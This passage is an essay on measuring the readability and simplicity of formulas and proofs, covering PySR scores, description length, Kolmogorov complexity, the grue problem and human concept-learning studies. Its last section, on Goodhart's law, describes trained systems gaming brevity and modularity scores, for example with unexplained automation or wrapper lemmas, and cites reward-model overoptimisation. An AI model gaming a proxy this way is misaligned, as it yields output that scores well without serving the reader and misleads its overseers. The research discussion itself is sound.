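PySR is a widely used open-source program for symbolic regression. The introduction to PySR's *High-Performance Symbolic Regression in Python and Julia* gives an example with data from the formula y = 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. The table shows the formulas the program found, with rounded constants. Complexity is the number of nodes (operators, variables and constants), so x₀ × x₀ has a complexity of three.

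| Formula | Nodes | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 | 1 | 42.35 | 0 |
| x₀² | 3 | 3.44 | 1.26 |
| x₀² − 0.28 | 5 | 3.36 | 0.01 |
| x₀² + cos(x₃) | 6 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| x₀² + 2.46 cos(x₃) | 8 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| x₀² + 2.54 (cos(x₃) − 0.197) | 10 | 0.00 | infinite |

The score measures how much the error falls for each node added since the previous row:

score = −(change in log error) / (change in nodes).

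For x₀², the score is log(42.35/3.44) / 2 ≈ 1.26. By default, PySR considers only formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest error, and picks the one with the highest score. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025), an application in physics, explains that this choice gives up a little accuracy for a much simpler formula.

In the example, the rule picks the last row, which fits exactly. If the search had stopped at eight nodes, the rule would have picked the eight-node formula, because no other came close to its error. Users can also select by score alone, which would have picked x₀² and left out the cosine.

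A formula's score also depends on which other formulas the search found. The formula x₀² + cos(x₃) scores 0.90 because the table compares it with the nearly useless x₀² − 0.28. Without that row, it would score 0.31.

Even the exact formula could be written more clearly. Multiplying out the bracket gives the constant −0.5, which a reader would probably prefer to see on its own. Both versions have ten nodes, so they can't be ranked by node count.

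Scientists who use the score sometimes choose formulas on other grounds. In *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), physicists ran PySR 25 times and mostly used its score to choose equations for the flow of protons in nuclear collisions, but in a few cases they chose mainly by accuracy. They also rejected any formula that became infinite within the range they had sampled, since it could give unphysical predictions there.

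### Four ways to measure complexity

The formulas x·y + z and sin(exp(cos(sin(x)))) both have five nodes. Raising x by 1 clearly raises x·y + z by y, but it takes some work to see that the nested formula is a wave between about 0.41 and 0.99 that repeats every π.

| Measure | x·y + z | sin(exp(cos(sin(x)))) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5 | 5 |
| Depth (number of levels) | 3 | 5 |
| Nodes, if sin, cos and exp count as 3 each | 5 | 13 |
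| Description length of the form, in nats | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Depth is the number of levels from the outermost operator down to the deepest variable. It separates these two formulas correctly, but it can mislead on others. A sum of eight variables has eight levels if the program adds them one at a time and four if it adds them in pairs, although a reader sees the same sum.

In a weighted count, some operators add more to the total than others. PySR counts all nodes equally by default, but its *Features and Options* guide explains how to change the weights and restrict what can go inside an operator. For example, a user can require every exponent to be a single constant or variable, which, according to the guide, helps a lot in getting interpretable equations. The user chooses the weights and restrictions, so they reflect the user's view of what is readable.

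The last row of the table uses a definition from *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022), in which writing down the form of a formula with k nodes and n different symbols takes k × log(n) nats. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The nested formula comes out shorter than x·y + z because it uses the sine twice and so needs four different symbols instead of five. On this pair, the measure with the most careful theory behind it favors the less readable formula.

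### Description length with the constants included

Description length has the advantage of measuring accuracy and complexity in the same unit. Bartlett and colleagues add up the lengths needed to encode the errors that remain after the fit, the form of the formula, and the values of its constants. The total is a version of L(H) + L(D given H) from the first section.

The cost of a constant θ depends on how precisely it needs to be written. If we round it to the nearest multiple of Δ, it takes log(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus log 2 for the sign. A smaller Δ makes the constant longer to write, while a larger one makes the formula fit worse. If I measures how sharply the fit worsens as the constant moves away from its best value, the expected cost that depends on Δ is

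I × Δ² / 24 − log(Δ),

which is smallest when Δ = √(12/I). Constants that the data determine precisely therefore need more digits and cost more.

AI Feynman, an earlier program that also drew on the minimum description length rule, uses the same very fine precision, 2⁻³⁰, for every constant. Bartlett and colleagues object that this value is arbitrary and heavily penalises real numbers compared with whole numbers and fractions. A constant near 1 takes about 30 bits to encode, even if the data barely determine its first digit.

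Bartlett and colleagues also replace the evolutionary search with an exhaustive one. Their program generates every formula of up to ten nodes from a chosen set of operators. It produced 5.2 million formulas, of which 134,234 remained after it removed the duplicates it could detect.

They applied the method to the expansion rate of the universe, H. In the standard theory, H follows the Friedmann equation, H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³, where x is the factor by which light has stretched on its way to us, θ₀ represents dark energy, and θ₁x³ represents matter. The table compares this equation with the formula that gave the shortest description of 32 measurements.

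| Formula for H² | Errors | Form | Constants | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀x² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 | 1 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 | 39 |

The Friedmann equation fits slightly better, but its form needs a much longer description. On a separate set of 1,590 supernovae, θ₀xˣ ranked first and the Friedmann equation ranked 37th.

Bartlett and colleagues don't conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. If z = x − 1, then xˣ is approximately 1 + z + z² + z³/2. Matter makes up about a third of the energy in the universe today, and with that value the Friedmann equation is proportional to 1 + z + z² + z³/3. The two are nearly the same for small z, where most of the data are. In simulations, the Friedmann equation had the shortest description with about 1,000 measurements of the current quality, or with as few as ten if each was accurate to within 5%. The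 shortest description therefore depends on how much data there is, but the meaning of the two terms in the Friedmann equation doesn't.

Desmond reports a stranger winner. Many theories say that the early universe expanded rapidly, driven by a field φ whose energy follows some unknown formula, and there are effectively only three measurements to test them. The formula with the shortest description was

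exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))).

The formula has six nodes and no constants. It produces a well-behaved period of expansion, but Desmond thinks it is unlikely to come from a sensible theory of particle physics.

He then replaced the k × log(n) term with a penalty learned from a catalogue of almost all published models of this expansion. The penalty was low for combinations of operators that physicists often use and high for rare ones. The top-ranked formula was now θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²) or θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ), depending on which operators the search allowed. Like LIBRARIAN's score for code, this penalty reflects what people write, so it is no longer a purely structural proxy.

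### Testing people on formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked people to work with formulas instead of just rating them. They generated 1,000 formulas at random and asked about them in an online survey. Some questions were about a formula's output, for example which of four numbers is closest to (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28 (the answer is −41). Others were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined.

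The survey received 334 responses, each with answers to eight questions. For each type of formula, Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence. They then fitted an equation to predict the result as a percentage:

79.1 − 0.2 × (nodes) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (functions) − 4.5 × (nested functions).

"Functions" means operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sine, and "nested functions" is the number of times one function acts directly on the result of another.

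By this equation, adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two nodes and one operation. Wrapping a sine around an existing sine lowers it by 8.6 points, more than nine times as much. The formula x·y + z scores 77, while sin(exp(cos(sin(x)))) scores 49 if we treat exp, which was not in the survey, like the other functions. The equation also scores sin(sin(x + y)) 4.5 points lower than sin(x) + sin(y), although the two formulas have the same symbols and therefore the same description length for their form.

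This is the most direct evidence that node count misses something that matters to readers, but the equation is rough. Virgolin and colleagues had only 73 data points after grouping similar formulas, and the equation explains about half of the variation. Their respondents, recruited through research departments, a Reddit mathematics forum and Twitter, were probably more comfortable with formulas than most people. The equation's target also combines correct answers with confidence, and students' confidence in their understanding of Cantor's proof only moderately predicted their test scores.

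Virgolin and colleagues then searched for formulas using the equation in place of node count. The formulas they found were often longer but contained fewer functions. On one dataset, Tower, the most accurate formulas typically had nine nodes instead of six, and their training error was 0.290 instead of 0.373. Their penalty under the equation was 3.8 points, the same as for nine nodes of plain arithmetic, compared with 8.4 for the shorter formulas. Virgolin and colleagues judged the new formulas to be at least as interpretable, but they did not run a second survey to check.

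A follow-up project, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (ML-PIE, 2021), learns a separate estimate for each user. The program collects the user's feedback on the formulas whose readability estimates are least certain, then updates the measure that guides the search. The learned measure may suit the user better than any fixed count, but it is a model of a human judge in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, with the risks they describe.

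### An expert's trust

A specialist may reject a formula that people can calculate with. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition run as part of SRBench, a benchmark for symbolic regression. In one track, programs had to predict the next day's COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state. The organisers argued that interpretability depends on the specialist's expertise, so they asked an infectious-disease expert to judge the formulas instead of relying only on a measure of complexity.

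The expert scored each program's best formula from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The final result was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust. A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low, so a short, accurate formula could not easily win if the expert distrusted it. For example, the harmonic mean of 1, 1 and 0.1 is 0.25, while the ordinary average is 0.7.

The only expert appears to be one of the paper's co-authors, so the scores can't show whether specialists agree. Trust is also a judgment, and an expert may trust a formula because it has the variables she expects, without being able to predict what it will do. Simplicity still came from a node count, which gives x·y + z and sin(exp(cos(sin(x)))) the same score.

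### Do people prefer shorter rules?

Some programs summarise data as rules, such as "if a film has won an award, people will like it", instead of formulas. Developers usually assume that rules with fewer conditions are easier to interpret. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) tested whether people prefer shorter rules, using nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 online participants on rules from four subject areas. They found no evidence that people did, and in two areas people preferred the longer rules.

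One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a more general one that includes it. Similarly, people may find the rule "the film won an award and has a famous director" more convincing than "the film won an award", even if the extra condition adds little to the prediction.

Fürnkranz and colleagues call a rule plausible if people are likely to accept it as an explanation, and comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it to new cases. Their experiment measured plausibility. A longer rule could be more convincing and still lead to more mistakes, because the reader has more conditions to check. The result is therefore evidence against using length to predict which explanations people accept, but it doesn't show whether short rules are easier to use.

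Their example of a rule that is easy to apply but hard to believe is that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is simple and consistent with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather.

### What scientists want from a law

Scientists usually interpret a formula by connecting it to things they already know. One requirement is that the units make sense, since adding a length to a time has no meaning. PySR can check this and adds a penalty, 1,000 by default, to the error of a formula that fails.

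The formula must also behave correctly in extreme cases. MOND, a theory that changes the laws of motion or gravity instead of assuming dark matter, predicts how stars move in galaxies. At high accelerations the formula must agree with Newton's laws, and at very low accelerations the observed acceleration must be proportional to the square root of the one Newton's laws predict from visible matter. Desmond reports that an exhaustive search found many formulas with shorter descriptions than the ones MOND researchers use. Most agreed with Newton's laws at high accelerations, but very few behaved correctly at low ones. The same happened with artificial data generated from a formula that has both properties, so the formula with the shortest description can lack a limit that the true formula has.

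Scientists also want the parts of a formula to stand for something. In the Friedmann equation, each term represents an ingredient of the universe. The exponent 2 in θ₀x² has no such meaning, and Bartlett and colleagues interpret it as a compromise between the exponents for matter (3) and dark energy (0).

The shortest form can even hide a law that the reader knows. In one benchmark, the exhaustive search recovered the formula behind the data as

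y = 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²).

This is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve. A statistician would recognise it immediately as exp(−x²/2) / √(2π), since 0.6065 ≈ 1/√e and 0.3989 ≈ 1/√(2π). But the familiar form has about 12 nodes, while the version the search found has seven. Desmond and his collaborators plan to let the program replace constants with whole numbers or values such as e and π when that shortens the description, which may help in such cases.

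Of five other leading programs in that test, only Operon found the bell curve, and its version had unnecessary constants. The test dates largely from 2022, and newer programs may do better. Exhaustive search is limited to short formulas because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length. In 2025, Desmond put the practical maximum at about ten nodes and hoped to raise it to about 13.

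A formula can come before the theory that explains it. Desmond notes that Planck's formula for the radiation from a hot body began as a fit to data and was later explained by quantum mechanics. An unfamiliar short formula may therefore be worth investigating, though a scientist can't tell from its length whether an explanation exists.

### Parsimony as a guard against overfitting

Short formulas would be worth looking for even if they were no easier to understand. A complicated formula can overfit, meaning that it fits the random errors in a dataset along with the real pattern, which makes its predictions worse on new data. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that learning programs need a bias towards simplicity to avoid overfitting, and object only to the assumption that simpler rules are easier to interpret.

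Readability and protection from overfitting sometimes point the same way. For the exploding stars, the most accurate formula that Bartlett and colleagues found was

H² = (θ₁ + 1/(θ₀ − x))^(θ₂ˣ),

which is harder to interpret than θ₀xˣ and fits only slightly better. Description length rejects it because the extra accuracy doesn't pay for the extra symbols and constants. But this argument would work equally well if nobody could read either formula. A user who only wants predictions could also test each candidate on data that the program hasn't seen.

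Neither safeguard shows how a formula will behave outside the range of the data. With the constants fitted to the 32 measurements, θ₀x² and the Friedmann equation give expansion rates of about 125 and 123 kilometres per second per megaparsec at x = 2. At x = 10, far beyond those measurements, they give about 623 and 1,219. The shorter formula is an adequate summary within the data. A cosmologist choosing between the figures at x = 10 needs either measurements from that period or a reason to think that matter thins out as the universe expands. The x³ in the longer formula expresses this thinning.

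## In whose language is description length measured?

Calculating a description length requires choosing a language, and no choice is neutral. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter for very long texts. But the proofs, functions and formulas that people read are usually short enough for the choice of language to determine which of two texts counts as simpler.

### The invariance theorem

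The most general form of description length is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in the language U that prints x. U must be universal, meaning that it can express any program a computer could run. A million alternating digits have low complexity because a short loop prints them.

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found the main result about this quantity in the 1960s, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. It is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a number c(U, V) such that, for every text x,

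|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c(U, V).

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) works by translation between two languages, LISP and Python. Suppose a Python interpreter written in LISP is t bits long, and let p be the shortest Python program that prints x. The interpreter followed by p is a LISP program that prints x, so the LISP complexity of x is at most t bits more than its Python complexity. A LISP interpreter written in Python, t′ bits long, gives the corresponding bound in the other direction. The constant is the larger of t and t′, and neither depends on x.

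If x is billions of bits long, a constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters.

### How large is the constant?

If x has a shorter description than y in Python, switching to LISP can lengthen x's description by up to t bits and shorten y's by up to t′ bits. The two languages are therefore certain to rank the texts the same way only if the original gap is more than t + t′ bits.

Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to give estimates that agree to within hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands. Hundreds of bits is still a lot for a short proof. The simple language model that Aryal trained on Mathlib needed about 5 bits per token for Mathlib's own code. At that rate, ProofOptimizer's 11-token proof that abc = −56 takes about 57 bits, and the 37-token version that states the values of a, b and c takes about 190. The difference of about 130 bits is within Kolmogorov's margin. The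 prover's original 214-token proof is over 1,000 bits longer than the shortest version, so reasonable languages would probably agree that it is the longest. They might not agree about which of the other two is shorter, which is the harder question for a reader.

The theorem does not require a language to be reasonable. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example. Suppose we toss a coin a million times and write down the result as a string s. In an ordinary language, the shortest program for s is almost certainly about a million bits long, because the program has to contain the string. But we can define a second language in which the program "0" prints s, and "1" followed by any ordinary program runs that program. This language is also universal, and in it s has a complexity of one bit.

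The same trick can produce any ranking. Given three proofs, define a language in which "1" prints the first, "01" prints the second and "001" prints the third, while three zeros followed by an ordinary program run that program. The proofs then have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, in whatever order we chose. This works for any finite collection, including all the proofs ever written. A language can also assign high complexity to an obvious pattern. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes one in which a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length.

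*A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) adds that the theorem does not show how quickly the estimates from two languages converge as texts get longer. *LT^2C^2* (2013) proposes a simple language for describing short sequences, for which the choice of machine is a fundamental problem.

### The exclusive-or example

A much smaller example shows the same effect without a rigged language. Suppose a rule sorts objects by colour, shape and size. We measure its length in literals, where each mention of a feature counts as one, with or without "not". The rule "red or square, but not both" is an exclusive-or. With only "and", "or" and "not", we have to write it as

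(red and not square) or (not red and square),

which has four literals. If the language has a symbol for exclusive-or, the rule is "red xor square", which has two.

| Rule | With and, or, not | With exclusive-or added |
|---|---|---|
| Red or square | 2 | 2 |
| Red and square and large | 3 | 3 |
| Red or square, but not both | 4 | 2 |

In the first language, the exclusive-or is the longest rule. In the second, it is shorter than "red and square and large" and the same length as "red or square". Each rule picks out the same objects in both languages.

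A programmer can define exclusive-or once, in a few symbols, and reuse it, so the difference is small and fixed. Plain logical formulas can't name a part and reuse it, so the gap grows with the number of features. The rule that an odd number of n features are present needs n literals with exclusive-or, but with only "and", "or" and "not" it needs 16 for four features and 64 for eight. The invariance theorem covers only universal languages, so it doesn't limit gaps of this kind.

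### Green and grue

Philosophers knew this problem before anyone defined Kolmogorov complexity. In 1955 Nelson Goodman asked why we expect emeralds we haven't yet examined to be green. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

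Goodman pointed out that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", "green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Now let "bleen" mean blue if examined before that date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for her the definition of "green" mentions a date.

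If emeralds can only be green or blue, grue is the exclusive-or example in disguise. An emerald is grue if

(examined and green) or (not examined and not green),

where "examined" means examined before the date. This has four literals. In the other vocabulary, "grue" has one literal and "green" has four. A count of literals can't choose between the vocabularies because it only starts once we have chosen one. Goodman's own answer was that we prefer "green" because people have a much longer history of using it to make predictions. That is a fact about people and their habits.

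### The vocabulary as a hidden reader

The choice of primitives, the words a language starts with, is therefore an implicit model of what the reader knows. A text is short for someone who already knows its vocabulary, and counting each word as one symbol assumes that the reader does.

The 40-token lemma from the first section shortens each proof that uses it from 15 tokens to 5. If three proofs use it, a reader who already knows the lemma has 15 tokens to read instead of 45, but a reader who doesn't must also read the lemma, for a total of 55. A program can't determine which total applies without information about the reader.

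A large enough vocabulary can make almost anything short, as Aksenov and colleagues show with whole numbers. Under the place notation described earlier, 999,999 takes 54 symbols. With a name for every perfect square, every whole number takes at most four symbols, because Lagrange proved that every whole number is a sum of at most four squares. But to read numbers up to a million this way, a person would have to know about 1,000 names, compared with half a dozen for the powers of ten. Aksenov and colleagues therefore describe good definitions as a balance between reaching further and not overtaxing people's memory. Their wrapped length is the length for an imaginary reader who knows every earlier item in Mathlib, and their unwrapped length is the length for one who knows only the primitives.

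This kind of reader model is much less detailed than the ones that worry Kumar and Garrabrant. A list of known words doesn't predict what people will approve of, so a system trained on it learns little about how to please them. But the list can still be wrong about what readers know.

### Which primitives do people use?

Psychologists have studied people's primitives by testing which rules they find easy to learn. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, showed people drawings of amoebas that varied in features such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Some of the amoebas belonged to a species. After a short study period, people saw each amoeba again and said whether it belonged to the species. Feldman tested 41 types of rule on 215 people and compared their accuracy with each rule's Boolean complexity, the number of literals in its shortest formula.

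Accuracy fell steadily as complexity rose. People also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together the two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Feldman's method gives "and" and "or" two literals each and exclusive-or four, matching the order of difficulty earlier researchers had found. Chater (2000), commenting on the study in *The logic of human learning*, suggested that Boolean complexity measures the "naturalness" of a concept, but asked how far the result would extend beyond rules of this kind. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, later reported that description length also accounted well for how people learn categories of other shapes, including very irregular ones.

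Six of Feldman's 41 types come from a 1961 experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Each type divides eight objects with three features (a, b and c) into two groups of four. People found type I easiest, then type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest.

| Type | An object belongs if | Feldman's count | Shortest with and, or, not | Shortest with exclusive-or added |
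|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is absent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | b is absent (when c is present) or a is absent (when c is absent) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | at most one feature is present | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | a is present exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | an even number of features are present | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Feldman's counts match the order of difficulty exactly, but two of his formulas aren't the shortest, because finding the shortest formula is computationally hard and he used shortcuts. Type III has the four-literal formula "(not c and not a) or (c and not b)", and type IV has the five-literal formula "(not a and (not b or not c)) or (not b and not c)". With the corrected counts, type III ties with type II, though people find type II easier. The measure still puts type I first and type VI last, but it fits the six types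 less well than Feldman reported.

The last column fits much worse. With exclusive-or in the language, type VI has three literals and should be easier than types III and IV, but people find it the hardest. This is evidence that the participants did not have exclusive-or as a ready-made idea.

Feldman thought instead that difficulty reflects the "intrinsic mathematical complexity" of a concept and not a bias peculiar to people. That follows only if "and", "or" and "not" are the right primitives for everyone. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman (2016) reject this assumption in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*. They connect the exclusive-or example to the grue problem and say that neither "red or square" nor its exclusive version is objectively more complex. They then use experiments to study which primitives people have. Each set of primitives makes different rules short and so predicts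 a different pattern of easy and hard rules, which can be compared with the pattern people show.

Piantadosi and colleagues ran an experiment with 108 rules, 34 of which used only features and logical connectives, such as "blue or a circle". Others involved relations between objects, such as choosing every object in a set that shares its shape with another. People judged which objects in a set fitted the hidden rule, received feedback and moved on to a new set. The researchers modelled a learner with imperfect memory who prefers rules that are short in a given language. They then worked out which languages made the model's guesses most like people's.

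The best languages had more connectives than the minimum needed to express every rule. They also included "for all objects" and "there exists an object", but not statements that range over all sets or properties of objects. This counts against languages with the fewest connectives. Every logical rule can be written using only NAND, which means "not both", but "red and square" then takes four literals, twice as many as "not both red and square".

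Piantadosi and colleagues mention Kolmogorov complexity as coming close to resolving the grue problem, since the choice of language changes it by at most a constant. This helps little with rules this short, because the constant is roughly the length of a definition of exclusive-or, and the rules differ in length by no more than that.

Later work suggests that even length in the best language does not fully explain people's answers. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) reanalysed the same data. Its model starts from the rule-based learners of Piantadosi and colleagues and then fine-tunes a neural network. It predicted people's answers on held-out learning sequences better than any of the 21 rule-based models. It also gave more weight to the simplest guesses, such as a single feature.

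Applying these results to proofs and programs has two limits. First, learning a hidden rule from examples is a different task from reading an argument. Second, Piantadosi and colleagues studied adults, whose primitives may include ideas they learned earlier in life. A mathematician has probably learned "compact" as a primitive in the same way, so her primitives differ from a first-year student's, and the student's will change during the course.

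### The search for a natural machine

One reply is that some languages are more natural than others, and that a mathematical definition of "natural" would let us choose a language without relying on anyone's judgment. Müller tried to find such a definition, based on the idea that an unnatural computer is hard to imitate. The rigged computer above can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single "1", but the ordinary one needs the million-bit string s to imitate the rigged one.

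He turned this into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal computer, which reads a random bit. After reading it, the computer behaves like some computer, usually a different one. If the new computer is universal, the walk moves there and repeats the process. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer in the long run, that share would measure how natural the computer is. The rigged computer would have a tiny share because the walk leaves it easily and almost never returns.

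Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist for the set of all universal computers. He constructed an infinite sequence of computers in which the first turns into the second with probability 1/2, the second into the third with probability 3/4, the third into the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at the first computer has at least that chance of never returning to it.

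Some smaller sets of computers have long-run shares, but someone has to choose the set. Müller shows that swapping the outputs of every computer in such a set, according to any fixed computable rule, produces another set that works just as well. He interprets the swap as renaming the things that the outputs describe. For example, a physicist encoding the state of a gas can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the two encodings differ by a swap of this kind. So do descriptions in terms of green and grue. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this renaming problem, and he expects all of them to fail.

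### Would any universal language do?

Another reply is that the choice of language is arbitrary but harmless. Solomonoff's method of prediction gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. If a computable rule generates a sequence, the method makes only a limited number of wrong predictions, and changing the language changes that limit only by a constant. This seems to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, in any universal language. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) confirms that the method is biased towards a certain kind of simplicity.

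The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argued in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that the success of Solomonoff's prediction method does not justify a preference for simplicity. The method succeeds because it gives some initial weight to every computable hypothesis, including the true one. Any other weighting that leaves none of them out would eventually succeed too, so calling the hypotheses with the most weight "simple" adds nothing to the guarantee.

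*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, and that computable approximations to it don't always converge on the same predictions. Token counts and similar proxies have to be computable, so the exact method's guarantee of convergence doesn't automatically apply to them.

The guarantee also fails for systems that act as well as predict. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts the results of its actions by Solomonoff's method and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a language with a very short description of a world in which departing from a fixed routine brings zero reward forever. While the agent follows the routine, this world looks the same as the ordinary one, so the agent never gets evidence against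 it. The agent therefore keeps to the routine unless the reward it expects from doing so becomes very low. With a suitable language, almost any routine can hold the agent this way, including a foolish one.

Requiring a short translation to and from some trusted language is a weak way to rule out such languages. If the agent will keep to the routine whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, translation in one direction takes just 10 bits. Leike and Hutter also argue that the requirement only shifts the choice to which language to trust.

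The contrast between predicting and acting is useful for thinking about readability. A predictor with a poor language makes mistakes that lead to its correction. A program that shortens proofs gets no such correction, because its score does not depend on whether anyone understands its vocabulary.

### Rissanen's practical codes

Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978, avoided universal languages by having the statistician first choose a family of hypotheses and then use the best code for that family.

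Suppose the family is all coins with a fixed chance of heads, and we toss a coin twice. Each possible result has a coin that makes it most likely. Two heads have probability 1 with a coin that always lands heads, and heads then tails has probability 1/4 with a fair coin. The four best probabilities are 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 2.5. Dividing each by 2.5 gives proper probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, without any guess about which coins are likely. A result with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so every result takes log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32 bits more than it would if we knew its best coin in advance.

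We still have to choose the family. We could define "hails", in the spirit of "grue", as heads on the first toss or tails on the second, and choose the family of coins with a fixed chance of hails.

| Result | Bits, if the chance of heads is fixed | Bits, if the chance of hails is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Tails, tails | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Heads, tails | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| Tails, heads | 3.32 | 1.32 |

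The code is equally good for both families but gives opposite answers. Rissanen's approach removes arbitrary choices within a family, as Bartlett and colleagues did when they calculated how precisely to write a constant, but the family itself still has to be chosen. In Desmond's search for models of the early universe, the top formula still depended on which operators the search allowed. Statisticians can accept this because they usually have reasons for their choice of family, such as knowing how coins work. For readable text, the choice would have to be based on what the reader knows.

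### Mathlib as the fixed language

The remaining answer is to pick a shared library and measure all description lengths against it. Mathlib is the obvious candidate for Lean proofs because it is public, every version has a label, and hundreds of people have agreed on its contents. Aryal calls it a kind of gold standard but also, in some sense, an arbitrary choice.

Measuring description length in Mathlib gives repeatable results as long as everyone uses the same version, but the results change when the library does. If someone adds a lemma that covers the hard step of a proof, the proof can become much shorter, although its readers know no more than they did. A token count also ignores the size of the library. Picking out one of Mathlib's roughly 300,000 declarations takes about 18 bits if all are equally likely. Doubling the library would add one bit to each citation, but each would still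 count as one token.

Mathlib also suits some readers better than others, because it roughly models what its contributors know or can quickly look up. Measured against Mathlib, OpenAI's typical project took more bits per token in all 17 areas of mathematics that the two libraries share, but most of the overall gap reflected naming habits. A student in a first analysis course is even further from Mathlib's vocabulary, and a proof that cites `isCompact_insert_range` is short only for a reader who knows that theorem.

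A smaller library could fit its readers better. For example, a lecturer could limit a program's library to the lemmas her course has covered. Citing `mul_add` would then count as one token, while citing an unfamiliar theorem would also add the length of its statement or proof. The list would still be a model of what the students know, but it would be explicit, and the lecturer could check it by asking them which lemmas they can state.

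## What happens when a capable system is trained to score well on these measures?

When training rewards a high score on a structural proxy, the system tends to find the easiest way to raise the score, which may not make the text any clearer. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical link between a goal and its proxy collapse. They describe four kinds, and the common ways of gaming brevity, modularity and description length each fit one of them fairly well.

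### Four ways a measure fails

Regressional Goodhart affects every proxy. An imperfect measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the text with the best score also favours a large error. Suppose a brevity score is clarity plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A proof that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points clearer than average. It is still a better choice than a random proof, but the gap between score and clarity grows as the search covers more candidates. In its last rounds, ProofOptimizer kept the shortest valid rewrite out of 1,024 attempts.

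Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a rule relating wind speed to height that stops working above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Brevity fails this way. Cutting the proof that abc = −56 from 214 tokens to 37 removes clutter, but cutting it further to 11 removes the values of b and c and leaves the rest of the proof to the command `nlinarith`. Unexplained automation saves tokens at any length, but it becomes the main way to save them only after the clutter is gone.

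El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that optimising a measure too much can be either useless or harmful, depending on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. If extreme gaps are fairly common, pushing the measure up can push the goal down. Automation probably makes such gaps common in formal proofs, because a one-token command can replace an argument of any length.

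In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are connected through something else, and changing the proxy directly breaks the connection. For example, a teacher who alters her students' grades does not teach them anything. Modularity has the same weakness. An author who sees how an argument divides will name its parts as lemmas, and the same insight makes the text clearer, so lemma counts and clarity may well rise together in human work. A program can raise the count without dividing the argument any better by adding wrappers, lemmas that only restate another result under a new name. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in which informative answers tend to be long, so optimising a learned reward produces longer answers that are no better.

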